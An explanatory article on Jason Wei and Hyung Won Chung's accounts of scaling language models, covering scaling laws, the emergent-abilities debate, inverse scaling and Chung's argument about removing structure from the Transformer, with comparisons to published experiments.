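# Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung on scaling paradigms for language models

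## Who Wei and Chung are and what they mean by a scaling paradigm

Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung are AI researchers who worked together at Google, OpenAI and Meta on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In talks and posts since 2024, they have tried to explain why these models improved so fast. Their short answer is scaling, meaning that developers found quantities they could keep increasing, above all the amount of calculation that goes into a model, and the models kept getting better as they did so. Wei divides this history into two "scaling paradigms", each a period in which progress came mainly from scaling one thing. Chung also argues that as calculation gets cheaper, methods with fewer built-in human assumptions overtake methods with more.

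### Two careers

Wei was a research scientist at Google Brain, an AI lab at Google, from 2020 to 2023. He says on his homepage that his work there popularized chain-of-thought prompting, instruction tuning and emergent phenomena. According to his list of papers, he and eight co-authors published chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. The user's prompt includes a few worked examples with the intermediate steps spelled out, and the model then writes its own steps before it answers. In another 2022 paper, Wei and fifteen co-authors defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack. At OpenAI he worked on o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and on deep research, an agent that searches the web to answer hard questions.

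Chung earned a doctorate at MIT and then joined Google Brain, where his homepage says he worked on whatever bottleneck was limiting further scaling. He worked on T5X, a software system for training very large models, and PaLM, one of Google's large models. He also helped develop the Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM families, which Google made by training existing models further on tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and about thirty other colleagues co-authored the 2022 paper on the Flan models with him. At OpenAI, Chung was a "foundational contributor" to o1 and deep research, and he led the training of Codex mini, a coding model.

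Wei and Chung moved to OpenAI together in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025). In July 2025 they left together for Meta, where they joined the "superintelligence" team, as Sherwood News reported in *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta*. The Decoder's title gives the team's name incorrectly. Wei has since left Meta for Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI developers with expert-made training data and tests. Mercor announced him as its chief scientist on 18 November 2026, as 机器之心 reported in *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026). Chung is probably still at Meta. IQ.wiki's *Hyung Won Chung* places him at Meta Superintelligence Labs, but the entry is undated and a weak source, and his own homepage still lists OpenAI as his employer.

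Wei and Chung both helped build the systems whose success they explain, so they have firsthand knowledge of the work and also a stake in the explanation.

### The talks

Wei and Chung gave only one talk together, a guest lecture in spring 2024 for CS25, Stanford's course on Transformers, the neural-network design that underlies nearly all current language models. They split it into two separate lectures. In the *Stanford CS25* recording, Wei speaks for about half an hour on why language models work so well, discussing how much a model can learn from next-word prediction and how reliably it improves with more compute. In the second half, Chung looks back over the early history of the Transformer and asks which of its design choices were useful only because compute was scarce at the time.

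Wei set out the two paradigms in a talk he gave alone in late 2024, after OpenAI had released a preview of o1 that September. Neither half of the Stanford lecture includes them. Princeton University's notice of *Scaling Paradigms for Large Language Models* lists Wei as the only speaker, on 21 November, and his homepage lists appearances at Berkeley and the University of Pennsylvania in the same month. The two-paradigm history is therefore Wei's, while the argument about structure is Chung's. Both draw on the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 thesis that general methods which use more compute beat methods built on human knowledge. Wei's slides include a page on it, and Chung's half of the Stanford lecture largely applies it.

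Two later talks differ somewhat from the others. In July 2025 Chung spoke on AI as "leverage", which he defines as any mechanism that turns a small change in input, or none, into a much larger output. He argued that AI agents combine the leverage of hired labour with that of software, which anyone can copy, and that their most important use will be in scientific research. Wei spoke to the Stanford AI Club on "3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025", a talk that Kim (2025) posted in October 2025 in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025*.

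### How a language model learns and answers

Wei's example at Stanford was an unfinished sentence: "Dartmouth students like to". A language model has a fixed vocabulary, which in his telling runs from "a" and "aardvark" to "zucchini", and for every word in it the model produces a probability that this word comes next. "Drink" might get 0.6 and "study" 0.3, while "aardvark" and "zucchini" get almost nothing. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

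Suppose the next word in the training text is "drink". Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to move the probability of "drink" from 0.6 towards 1. Wei loosely describes the loss as the distance between the right word's probability and 1, though the usual formula is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.51, 0.9 gives about 0.11, and 1 gives zero. Researchers track the average loss over a very large body of text. This average cannot fall to zero because some words are impossible to guess. In his blog post *Six intuitions about large language models*, Wei gives the example "Jason Wei's favorite color is".

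Nobody has to label the data for this kind of training, because the right answer is the next word in the text. Any text can therefore supply exercises. Researchers call this stage pretraining.

Compute is the amount of calculation involved. For pretraining, Wei treats it as the amount of data times the size of the model, since each word of the text passes through the network and a larger network does more arithmetic on each word. Doubling both the data and the model size therefore quadruples the compute.

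When a model answers a question, which the field calls inference, its parameters stay fixed, unlike in training. The model computes probabilities for the next word from the question, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each word requires another run, so a long answer uses more compute than a short one. During the years of pure next-word prediction, researchers focused mostly on the compute used in training. Wei's second paradigm depends on compute used during inference as well.

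### Scaling as Wei defines it

The slides for Wei's *Scaling paradigms for large language models* begin by comparing language models from 2019 and 2024. Those from 2019 could barely write a coherent paragraph and could not reason at all, while those from 2024 could write an essay on almost anything and compete with good human programmers and mathematicians. Wei attributes the difference to scaling, which he defines as putting oneself in a situation where one can "move along a continuous axis and expect sustained improvement".

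The axis is usually compute, data or model size. For example, Google trained PaLM in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each roughly eight times the size of the one before. The word "expect" in Wei's definition implies that a developer has grounds, before paying for the next model, to believe it will be better. Because the steps along the axis are multiplications, improvement can be sustained in Wei's sense even if each further gain costs several times as much as the last.

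The definition also applies to smaller models. Wei ended his half of the Stanford talk by advising students to plot a scaling curve for whatever they are working on. Suppose a student trains a model further on a set of examples and beats the baseline, which is the result without that extra training. This one result reveals little about what to do next, so the student repeats the experiment with half the examples. If the score is as good as before, the curve has flattened, and collecting more data would probably be wasted effort. If the score falls about midway between the baseline and the full result, more data should help. If it is barely above the baseline, the curve is getting steeper, and the next batch may help even more. Three points are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, and Wei's own work on emergent abilities includes cases where performance stays flat for a long stretch and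 then climbs. But the exercise does apply the definition, because it helps the student judge whether more of the same will improve the results.

Wei contrasts this with how the field worked from the early 2010s to 2017. Researchers picked a benchmark (a fixed test with a score), such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs whose contents programs competed to identify. They started from a baseline and added improvements one at a time: a better architecture, an inductive bias (an assumption about the problem, built into the model), a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and some tuning of the settings. In Wei's parody, a successful paper of that period beat the baseline by 5% with half the compute. In a scaling project, by contrast, researchers deliberately use more compute.

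In the older style of research, the inputs and right answers were given, and researchers worked on improving the model that connected them. Wei argues that much of the effort now goes into the data. He adds that models now need testing on many dimensions at once, that the field has too few tests that are hard enough for them, and that teams have grown. In his slides, he credits o1 to "most of the company".

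Wei separates the two periods more sharply than the history supports. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, was the kind of new architecture that the older style of research aimed to produce, and the first paradigm was built on it. The second also needed a new idea, which was to have a model write out its reasoning. It would be fairer to say that researchers still need ingenuity to find something to scale, and that a great deal of progress then comes from scaling it. This claim is weaker than "scaling has been the engine of progress", but it is consistent with most of Wei's argument.

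### Why scale, and why people were slow to do it

Wei's case for scaling is economic. People want AI to do a great many tasks, and without scaling, each improvement requires ingenuity in a new direction. Clever ideas are scarce and tend to help with one task at a time. Scaling lets a developer improve capability reliably, even if at great expense. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how general the developer's measure of capability is. Hardly anyone would spend a fortune to raise a narrow measure by a few points, such as the accuracy of a program that names objects in photographs. But Wei thinks even extreme investment is justified when the measure is so general that a better score means a better model for thousands of purposes.

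Loss on next-word prediction is a general measure only if a model that predicts text better also translates, calculates and explains better. Wei believes that it does, because text of every kind contains exercises in all these tasks. The economic argument depends on this empirical claim, so it is only as strong as the evidence for the claim.

Wei lists obstacles that kept the whole field from adopting scaling at once, and some are technical. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to divide the training among many, which takes expertise that few people had. Hardware fails mid-run. Sometimes the loss diverges, rising when it should fall, and the team has to find out why. Compute is also expensive. Much of Chung's work at Google was on problems like these. T5X exists because training at this scale needs its own software.

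Wei calls the other obstacles psychological. He thinks researchers like inductive biases because they find it satisfying to understand a problem and build that understanding into a model. Scaling is also unlike human learning. Children don't learn to speak by reading a sizeable part of the internet, so a method that works that way can look like a mistake. Science also rewards novelty, and getting a known method to run on a much larger cluster is engineering, which may not look like a discovery. Wei offers no data for these claims. They are an insider's impression of his own profession and, like all such accounts, treat past disagreement with the winning side as a matter of temperament. Some sceptics had a better reason, which was that nobody could yet know how far the curves would continue. Wei himself writes in his slides that scaling "was not obvious at the time".

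In the first of Wei's two paradigms, which he dates from 2018 and considers still under way, developers scale next-word prediction by training larger models on more text. In the second, which OpenAI began with o1, they scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The model makes its own attempts at problems, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to success. The model can then think for longer before it answers. The case for the overall view rests on the record of next-word prediction, Chung's reading of the Transformer's history, and the results of reasoning models since o1.

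## The first paradigm: scaling next-word prediction

### What a model learns from predicting words

Wei calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" because a model has to get better at many different things at once to lower its loss on a large and varied body of text. In his Stanford lecture with Chung, he illustrates this using unfinished sentences that each have a good and a bad continuation. Continuing "In my free time, I like to" with "code" and not "banana" takes some grammar. Completing "The capital of Azerbaijan is" takes world knowledge, and completing an answer key that reads "3 + 8 + 4 =" takes arithmetic. In his example of spatial reasoning, Iroh is making tea in the kitchen with Zuko standing next to him, and then Zuko leaves. A good model should predict that Zuko left the kitchen and not the store.

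Most text is messier than this. Wei uses a Wikipedia sentence that begins "Biden married Neilia" (the lecture transcript mistakenly has "Amelia"). The next word is "Hunter", a fact about Joe Biden's first wife, followed by a comma, "a" and "student". Wei labels these four steps world knowledge, "comma prediction", grammar and "impossible?" in *Intuitions on language models*, a set of slides from September 2024. Instead of "student", the last word could just as well have been "woman".

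These examples show that ordinary text contains exercises in many skills, but not that a model learns the skills they seem to require. Any program that favours recently seen words is likely to guess "kitchen", even without representing where Zuko was standing. Wei has to use test scores, and how they change as models grow, as evidence that models learn these skills.

### The scaling law and its correction

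The law Wei relies on comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, the length of text a model could see at once, and the number of examples in each training step. Within wide limits, the shape of the network hardly affected the loss, which depended mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute.

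For compute, with the budget divided as well as possible between model size and data, the fitted curve is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant. This is a power law, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The small exponent means that progress is steady but expensive. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

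Wei stresses the range of the data, which he puts at seven orders of magnitude of compute, a factor of ten million. He argues that it would be surprising if a trend that has held over that range broke at the next step. Kaplan and colleagues also saw no sign of a bend, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The best later support is that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of its compute, a result Wei includes in his slides.

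Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text was less successful. They recommended using most of any additional compute for larger models, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and several of the largest models of the next two years were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

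Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that these models were too big for the amount of text they had seen. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. Their fits imply that a developer should increase model size and data in about equal proportion.

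They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally falls during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, so a model stopped early looked worse than it would have with a schedule fitted to the shorter run. This distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and data. Many of the models in Kaplan's study were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

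Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new rule at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Wei's shorthand of compute as data times model size therefore omits how compute is split between the two, which can make models trained with the same compute quite different. The result still supports his broader point, because the gain came from a better-measured scaling curve and not from a new architecture.

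Wei says the field cannot explain well why larger models predict better. He offers two "hand-wavy" reasons. A small model has few parameters and can store only a limited selection of facts, while a large one has room to memorise obscure ones. A small model also still has difficulty with grammar, so it relies on simple correlations, while a large model has the capacity for the more complicated calculations needed to predict hard words.

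### How a smooth total can hide a sudden gain

If loss is so predictable, it seems odd that the abilities of language models kept surprising people. Wei's explanation is that the total is an average over all the tasks hidden in the text. In his slides on the two paradigms, Wei writes overall accuracy as a weighted sum, with made-up weights:

overall accuracy = 0.002 × grammar + 0.005 × knowledge + 0.0001 × math + …

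If accuracy on math rises from 0 to 90%, the total rises by 0.0001 × 90, or 0.009 percentage points, which is too small to notice on a graph of overall accuracy. And if overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, grammar may not have improved at all, because it was already nearly perfect, while a harder skill may have gone from useless to good.

The sum shows only that sudden gains are possible. To find out how common they are, Wei looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, and sorted 202 of them by the shape of their scaling curves. In the lecture he gave the shares from memory:

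| Accuracy as models grow | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Rises smoothly | 29% |
| Stays near chance, then rises suddenly (emergent) | 33% |
| Stays flat | 22% |
| Shows no correlation with size | 13% |
| Gets worse (inverse scaling) | 2% |

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 58, 67, 45, 27 and 5 tasks in its categories, which match the percentages he recalled apart from rounding. Sorting the tasks was partly a matter of judgement, since someone had to decide what counts as near chance. Two co-authors made the emergent labels together and kept those they agreed on.

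One of the paper's examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, later beat chance when it reached 540 billion parameters.

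The same paper contains evidence that a model's abilities depend on more than its size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though both are more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

### When larger models do worse

Wei's example of inverse scaling is a prompt that tells the model to repeat "all that glisters is not glib" and then starts the sentence again, stopping before the last word. The right answer is "glib". In his telling, a very small model gets this right, a somewhat larger one gets it wrong, and a large one gets it right again. He explains the dip by splitting the prompt into three subtasks:

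| | Very small model | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat text | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct the quotation to "gold" | no | yes | yes |
| Follow the instruction | no | no | yes |
| Answer | glib | gold | glib |

The small model fails because it has learned the proverb but not how to follow an instruction that conflicts with it. As models get larger, performance on the whole task falls and then rises, even though performance on each subtask never falls.

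The pattern has some experimental support. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and gave prizes to 11 of 99 entries. In one winning task, Resisting Correction, models must copy sentences that contain small errors, and larger models more often correct the errors. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one.

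The recovery was often less complete than in the lecture. On Resisting Correction itself, the largest PaLM did about as well as the smallest or worse. Wei and colleagues called the explanation based on competing subtasks speculative and did not test it. Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 4% to 11% of the questions in five standard tests, across four families of open models. The paper picked out these individual questions because larger models did worse on them, so larger models may still do better on the tests as a whole.

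### Are the jumps real?

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), the best-known objection to emergence, argues that the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden jump on a graph.

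Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match, scores for the same answers improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

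When someone asked about this at Stanford, Wei said that people should read the paper and decide for themselves. He said that changing the metric changes how the curve looks, but that the abilities are real. He had given a fuller answer in 2023 in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so a metric that gives partial credit for 37 is of little use to them. He added that some tasks still show a sharp bend under smoother metrics, and that nobody had shown how to use such metrics to predict when a jump will come.

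The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had found in 2022, on six emergent tasks, that loss was already falling in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that large models can add and small ones mostly cannot. The two sides still dispute whether every jump is a smooth improvement that a harsh scoring rule makes look sudden, and later work found that some are not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two large multiple-choice tests rose sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics.

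Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that differs from both. They trained hundreds of small Transformers to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They tested the models on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train one model per size, so they see a jump when one model fails and the next larger one succeeds. The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, and when they retrained small versions of Qwen, an open language model, on multiple-choice questions. Very large models cost too much to train hundreds of times, so it is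 unknown how far this explains the jumps Wei listed.

Irregular curves are also common outside BIG-Bench. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. Small changes in set-up could affect whether a task did so. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. By 2026, reviews had settled on a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

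Wei is therefore right that the jumps are more than an artefact, but this creates a difficulty for his definition of scaling, which requires that a developer can expect sustained improvement. A developer who pays for a larger run can be fairly sure of a lower loss, but often cannot be sure that the model will gain a particular skill customers want. Emergent abilities, by definition, cannot be predicted from smaller models.

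### Do larger pretraining runs still pay?

Doubts about the first paradigm grew in late 2024. Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes reports that the top labs were struggling to produce a better next generation of models. These reports do not show that the scaling law had failed, because a power law with an exponent of 0.05 predicts small gains from large increases in compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, using a hundred times the compute lowers the loss by about 21%, and using ten times lowers it by only 11%. A developer who increased compute tenfold and hoped for a 21% reduction would be disappointed even if the law held exactly.

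Data is a more serious constraint. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a model ten times the size of Chinchilla needs ten times as much text (14 trillion tokens) and therefore a hundred times the compute. The supply of good text is much harder to increase than the supply of chips, and if developers fill the gap with worse text, the old scaling curve no longer applies.

Research published in 2026 gives some reason to think larger runs still help. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the training data stays the same, even when the size, architecture and training settings change. If so, a run that lowers the loss should still produce a more capable model overall, though not on every task. This evidence is indirect and does not show that the improvement is worth the price. A direct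 test would compare two leading models that differ only in the compute used for pretraining. But companies usually change the data and the later stages of training between releases as well, so outsiders cannot separate the effects.

Bigger pretraining runs probably still make better models, with each improvement taking much more compute than the last. Whether a bigger run is worthwhile depends on what else that compute could be used for. Wei's slides from late 2024 are consistent with this. He thought that the first paradigm might even lead to artificial general intelligence, but that this would be difficult because some words are much harder to predict than others, and a plain next-word predictor uses the same amount of compute for each.

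## Less structure, more compute: Chung's case from the Transformer

The scaling law describes what happens when developers put more compute into a Transformer, but it does not explain why nearly all of them chose to scale the same simplified version. In the second half of Wei and Chung's Stanford lecture, Chung attributed that choice to the falling price of compute. He warned the audience that the talk would be "very strongly opinionated".

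### Cheaper compute as the driving force

Chung thinks researchers spend too much effort keeping up with new results and too little studying how the field changes. He recommends finding the dominant force behind a change, understanding it well and then projecting it forward. He demonstrates this by dropping a pen. Air resistance is very hard to calculate, but the pen is heavy enough that he can ignore it and consider only gravity, which gives a distance fallen of ½gt² after t seconds. Prediction becomes hopeless when many strong forces interact, but Chung argues that AI research is more predictable than it looks because one force governs most of it.

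That force is the falling price of compute. Chung shows a plot by Sutton of how much calculation $100 has bought over more than a century. The amount grows about tenfold every five years, or doubles roughly every 18 months. Chung knows of no other trend as strong and long-lasting, and he advises researchers to exploit it rather than compete with it.

Cheaper compute alone explains less of the recent progress than this suggests. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, so a lab with a fixed budget would have to wait five years for prices to fall enough to get that improvement. Developers moved faster because they also spent far more money. Chung's phrase "associated scaling" covers this spending, but budgets depend on what investors believe, which is much harder to project than the century-old trend in the price of compute.

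### Why structure helps first and hurts later

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton bases his case for general methods on 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building their knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but methods based on search and learning eventually did better.

Chung calls Sutton's essay the most important piece of writing in AI. In his summary, researchers have made progress by developing ever more general methods, with weaker modelling assumptions, and adding more data and compute. Chung adds data to Sutton's account and judges a method by how much its designers assumed, whereas Sutton's criterion is how well it uses compute.

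Chung distrusts built-in assumptions because people tend to teach machines "how we think we think". Nobody understands human thought at a low level, so these assumptions are likely to be partly wrong. They can still be a useful shortcut when compute is scarce, but they later limit what the machine can learn.

Chung draws this as a graph of performance against compute. A method with more structure starts out better but levels off, and one with less structure, which barely works at first, keeps improving and overtakes it. A method with even less structure needs much more compute before it starts to work. If today's compute falls at a point where the second method has passed the first and the third does not yet work, a researcher should use the second, even though the third would eventually perform best.

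Chung argues that some amount of structure is best at any given level of compute, data and algorithms, so less is not always better. He says researchers should add that structure, then remove it when they have more compute and data and better algorithms. He thinks they rarely remove it, because they can publish a paper on a clever new component but gain very little from taking one out.

This qualification makes the argument more sensible but also harder to test. The graph has no numbers, so whenever a structured method is ahead, a supporter can say there isn't enough compute yet. Chung needs a case where the curves have already crossed, and he looks for one in the history of the Transformer.

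### Two kinds of Transformer

A Transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the vectors by taking their dot products. A high dot product means two tokens are closely related, and each token draws most of its information from the tokens most related to it.

The original 2017 Transformer has two stacks, an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. In Chung's example, the encoder processes "That is good" and the decoder generates "Das ist gut". Every word in the encoder can attend to every other word, but a word in the decoder can attend only to itself and earlier words, because later words do not exist yet when the model is generating text. The decoder uses the encoder's output through a separate operation called cross-attention.

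BERT, which Google released in 2018, keeps only the encoder. It can label a sentence as positive or negative but cannot write one. Dropping text generation made the problem much easier and raised scores on the tests of the time, but Chung thinks it was of little use in the long run. GPT-3 and most later language models keep only the decoder. They treat the input and the answer as one long sequence and process both in a single stack.

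Chung argues that the encoder-decoder and decoder-only designs are more alike than they look, and he turns one into the other with four changes:

| | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only |
|---|---|---|
| How the answer attends to the input | Separate cross-attention | The same attention that links words within the answer |
| Parameters | One set for the input, another for the answer | One shared set |
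| What each layer of the answer sees | The encoder's final layer | The same layer of the input |
| Attention within the input | In both directions | Usually only to earlier words |

He says little against cross-attention, except that its parameters have the same shape as those of ordinary attention, so one set can do both jobs. In a later experiment that supports him, *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) merged the two kinds of attention in a model with about 2 billion parameters in each stack. This removed 6.5% of the parameters and lowered the average test score only from 47.8 to 47.5.

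Separate parameters make sense if the input and the answer are very different kinds of text. They were reasonable for translation, where one stack could specialise in English and the other in German. But a general model should combine what it learns from German and English text. Separate parameters make even less sense in a chat, because the model's answer in one turn is part of its input in the next.

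Chung's worry about the encoder's final layer is more speculative. In image networks, low layers detect edges and high layers detect things like a cat's face. If text networks are similar, an early decoder layer that attends only to the encoder's final layer may get information at the wrong level of abstraction. Chung noticed no harm from this in T5, a Google encoder-decoder model with up to 24 encoder layers, and is uneasy only about networks with ten or a thousand times as many layers.

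Two-way attention over the input helps if a model needs the words after a given word to understand it. Chung recalls that it added perhaps 20 points on SQuAD, a reading test from BERT's time, but he thinks larger models gain little from it. It also requires more computation in conversation. Suppose a user writes "How are you?", the model replies "Bad" and the user asks "Why?" With one-way attention, the model can store its calculations for the first two messages, because later messages don't change them. With two-way attention, "How" can attend to "Bad", so the model has to process the whole conversation again at every turn.

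### Testing the assumptions

For the Flan project, Chung and Wei fine-tuned (further trained) models on 1,832 academic tasks. They spent 99% of their time on PaLM, a decoder-only model, and about three days on T5, an encoder-decoder model. To Chung's surprise, T5 gained much more. He hypothesizes that academic tasks have long inputs, to make them difficult, and short answers, because long ones are hard to grade. T5's encoder and decoder therefore received very different text, as the encoder-decoder design assumes. He expects this advantage to disappear now that people want long answers.

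He did not test this hypothesis, and T5 and PaLM differ in much more than their architecture. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, made a better-controlled comparison at Google DeepMind. They trained both designs from scratch at five sizes on the same 1.6 trillion tokens, and then fine-tuned them on the Flan tasks. The decoder-only models learned to predict every token. The encoder-decoder models read the first half of each passage and predicted the second, so they had only half as many tokens to predict. These are the average scores when the prompt contained no worked examples:

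| | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, pretrained | 18.1 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| Decoder-only, pretrained | 21.1 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 31.1 |
| Encoder-decoder, fine-tuned | 31.2 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| Decoder-only, fine-tuned | 30.0 | 43.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| Decoder-only with two-way attention, fine-tuned | 33.7 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 63.0 |

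The pretraining results partly match Chung's graph. The encoder-decoder models predicted text slightly better at low compute, and the decoder-only models did better at higher compute. But the more structured encoder-decoder models did not level off. Both designs improved at similar rates, and the gap between them stayed small. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the decoder-only models did better because their training objective makes fuller use of the text, so the crossing may have little to do with architecture.

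Fine-tuning reproduced the surprising Flan result. At 8 billion parameters, the encoder-decoder gained about 40 points and the decoder-only model 27, but they finished less than two points apart. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the encoder-decoder gained more mainly because it started lower.

The last row of the table helps to separate two of Chung's claims. A decoder-only model that could attend in both directions over its input beat the encoder-decoder at every size, so separate parameters were unnecessary, as he argued. But two-way attention still helped. It added 3.8 points at the smallest size and 4.8 at the largest, with no sign that scale was making it redundant. (The gains were less regular when the prompt included worked examples, and at 4 billion parameters the score fell slightly.)

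Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, also found a benefit from two-way attention. They copied the parameters of the decoder-only Gemma 2 models into both stacks of an encoder-decoder, then trained it on up to 2 trillion more tokens. After training on instructions and human preferences, the model converted from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 averaged 46.1, against 39.0 for the original, and the one converted from the 9-billion-parameter version averaged 64.5, against 59.6. The converted models have twice the parameters but take about the same compute to run, since each token passes through only one of the stacks. When the researchers restricted the smaller model's encoder to one-way attention, its score on instruction tests fell by 4.7 points.

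The extra training does not fully explain the gains. Gemma 2 2B reached 48.6 on the pretraining tests after another 6 trillion tokens, while the converted model scored 49.7. The doubled parameter count may explain some of the rest. Converting a decoder-only model also worked better at this size than training an encoder-decoder from scratch, which scored 47.1. Chung advises adding structure while compute is scarce and removing it later. Here the researchers did most of the training with less structure and added more afterwards, an option his graph doesn't show.

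These experiments stop at 9 billion parameters per stack, while the largest PaLM has 540 billion, so Chung could still be right about very large models. He says that he and his colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds of attention when fine-tuning the Flan models, but he calls this "highly anecdotal". The speed tests used single questions rather than long chats, so they don't refute his point about reprocessing conversations. The decoder-only design has clear practical advantages, but there is little evidence that it became dominant because the encoder-decoder reached a limit.

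Chung does not think architecture matters much. After the lecture, he mentioned a 2021 paper in which he, Sharan Narang and others tried about 60 modifications of the Transformer and found that nearly all performed about the same. This is a good reason to be sceptical of clever new components. It also makes the Transformer a weak example of structure doing harm, because if most design choices make little difference, removing them will not help much.

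### What counts as structure, and who is following the lesson?

In the discussion after Wei and Chung's talks, someone suggested that sharing parameters might be more structure, not less. Chung admitted this was "somewhat subjective", but replied that assuming the input and answer are different is stronger than treating everything as one sequence. The questioner had a point, because a model with two sets of parameters could still learn to make them identical, so sharing only removes options. One-way attention is also a restriction. If structure means fewer degrees of freedom, as Chung says elsewhere in the talk, the decoder-only design has more of it in both respects. His argument works better if structure means assumptions about the task, but people can disagree about how to count those.

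Chung took a cleaner example from computer vision. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that an object is the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Researchers used to consider this assumption very important, but Chung thinks it now stops models from learning something more general.

Another questioner objected that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is ending. Chung called this a red herring because what matters is how much compute people can get, which graphics chips and lower-precision arithmetic have kept growing. He suggested that engineers could also build a settled architecture directly into chips. The questioner replied that this would not produce exponential growth, and Chung answered, half joking, that machines would eventually be better than people at designing chips. The objection is serious because engineers can halve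 the precision of a number only a few times, and building one architecture into chips adds structure that would be very expensive to remove.

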